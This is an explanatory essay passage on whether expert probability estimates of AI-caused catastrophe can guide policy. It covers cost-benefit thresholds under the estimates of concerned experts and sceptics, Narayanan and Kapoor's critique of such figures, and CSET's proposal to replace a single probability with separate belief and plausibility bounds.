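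Reporting the camps' estimates separately lets an analyst work out whether the disagreement matters for a decision. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth. If the risk is 20%, the rule removes two percentage points and is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be at least 50 times as costly as the rule. If the risk is 0.12%, the catastrophe would have to be about 8,300 times as costly.

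If the true ratio is 10,000, both camps should support the rule, and the client needn't decide who is right. One sceptic similarly said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance. If the ratio is 1,000, the concerned group's estimate supports the rule but the sceptics' doesn't. The combined figures of 10% and 1.7% would also support it, so a client who saw only one of those might never learn that the decision depended on the concerned group's view.

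This calculation assumes that both camps think the rule would work equally well. But a worried expert may consider the rule useless against a superhuman AI, while a sceptic may think it would prevent most accidents. The analyst should therefore ask each camp about the rule's effect as well as the risk.

### Are the numbers fit for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, object to any use of such estimates in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a probability can rest on the frequency of similar events, on a well-tested theory or on personal judgement. There are no similar events or well-tested theories for extinction by AI, so estimates of it rest on judgement alone. Forecasting records can't show that this judgement is reliable, because someone could overstate tiny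 risks by a factor of a hundred and still have an excellent record.

A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters whose true probability is 0.01%. Probably none will happen. But there would be a 37% chance of seeing none even if 1% were correct, so the forecaster's record would look fine. It would take about 300 such questions without a disaster to cast serious doubt on the 1% estimate.

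Defenders of the estimates reply that a government can't avoid judging the risk. If it rejects a rule that would cut the risk by a tenth and cost a thousandth as much as the catastrophe, a simple cost-benefit comparison implies that it puts the risk below 1%. That judgement is easier to challenge if it is written down. Published estimates also let people say whether they are more or less worried than a known group, and why.

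Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible. This resembles evaluating each policy under both views, except that the sceptics get a veto. The rule is sensible for cheap measures with other benefits, such as better computer security. For an expensive measure whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe, it amounts to siding with the sceptics, which the evidence from the tournament doesn't justify either.

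Their objection is strongest against a single combined figure, which can differ by a factor of six or seven depending on the formula used to combine the estimates. It applies less to using estimates to find where people disagree, since the collaboration's most useful results were about timing and cruxes.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers, because uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. In its example, a die has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which measures belief, and at most 4/6, which measures plausibility. A policymaker who saw both numbers would know how much depends on the three unknown sides. For AI, an analyst would first have to decide which arguments count as evidence, and the two camps also disagree about that.
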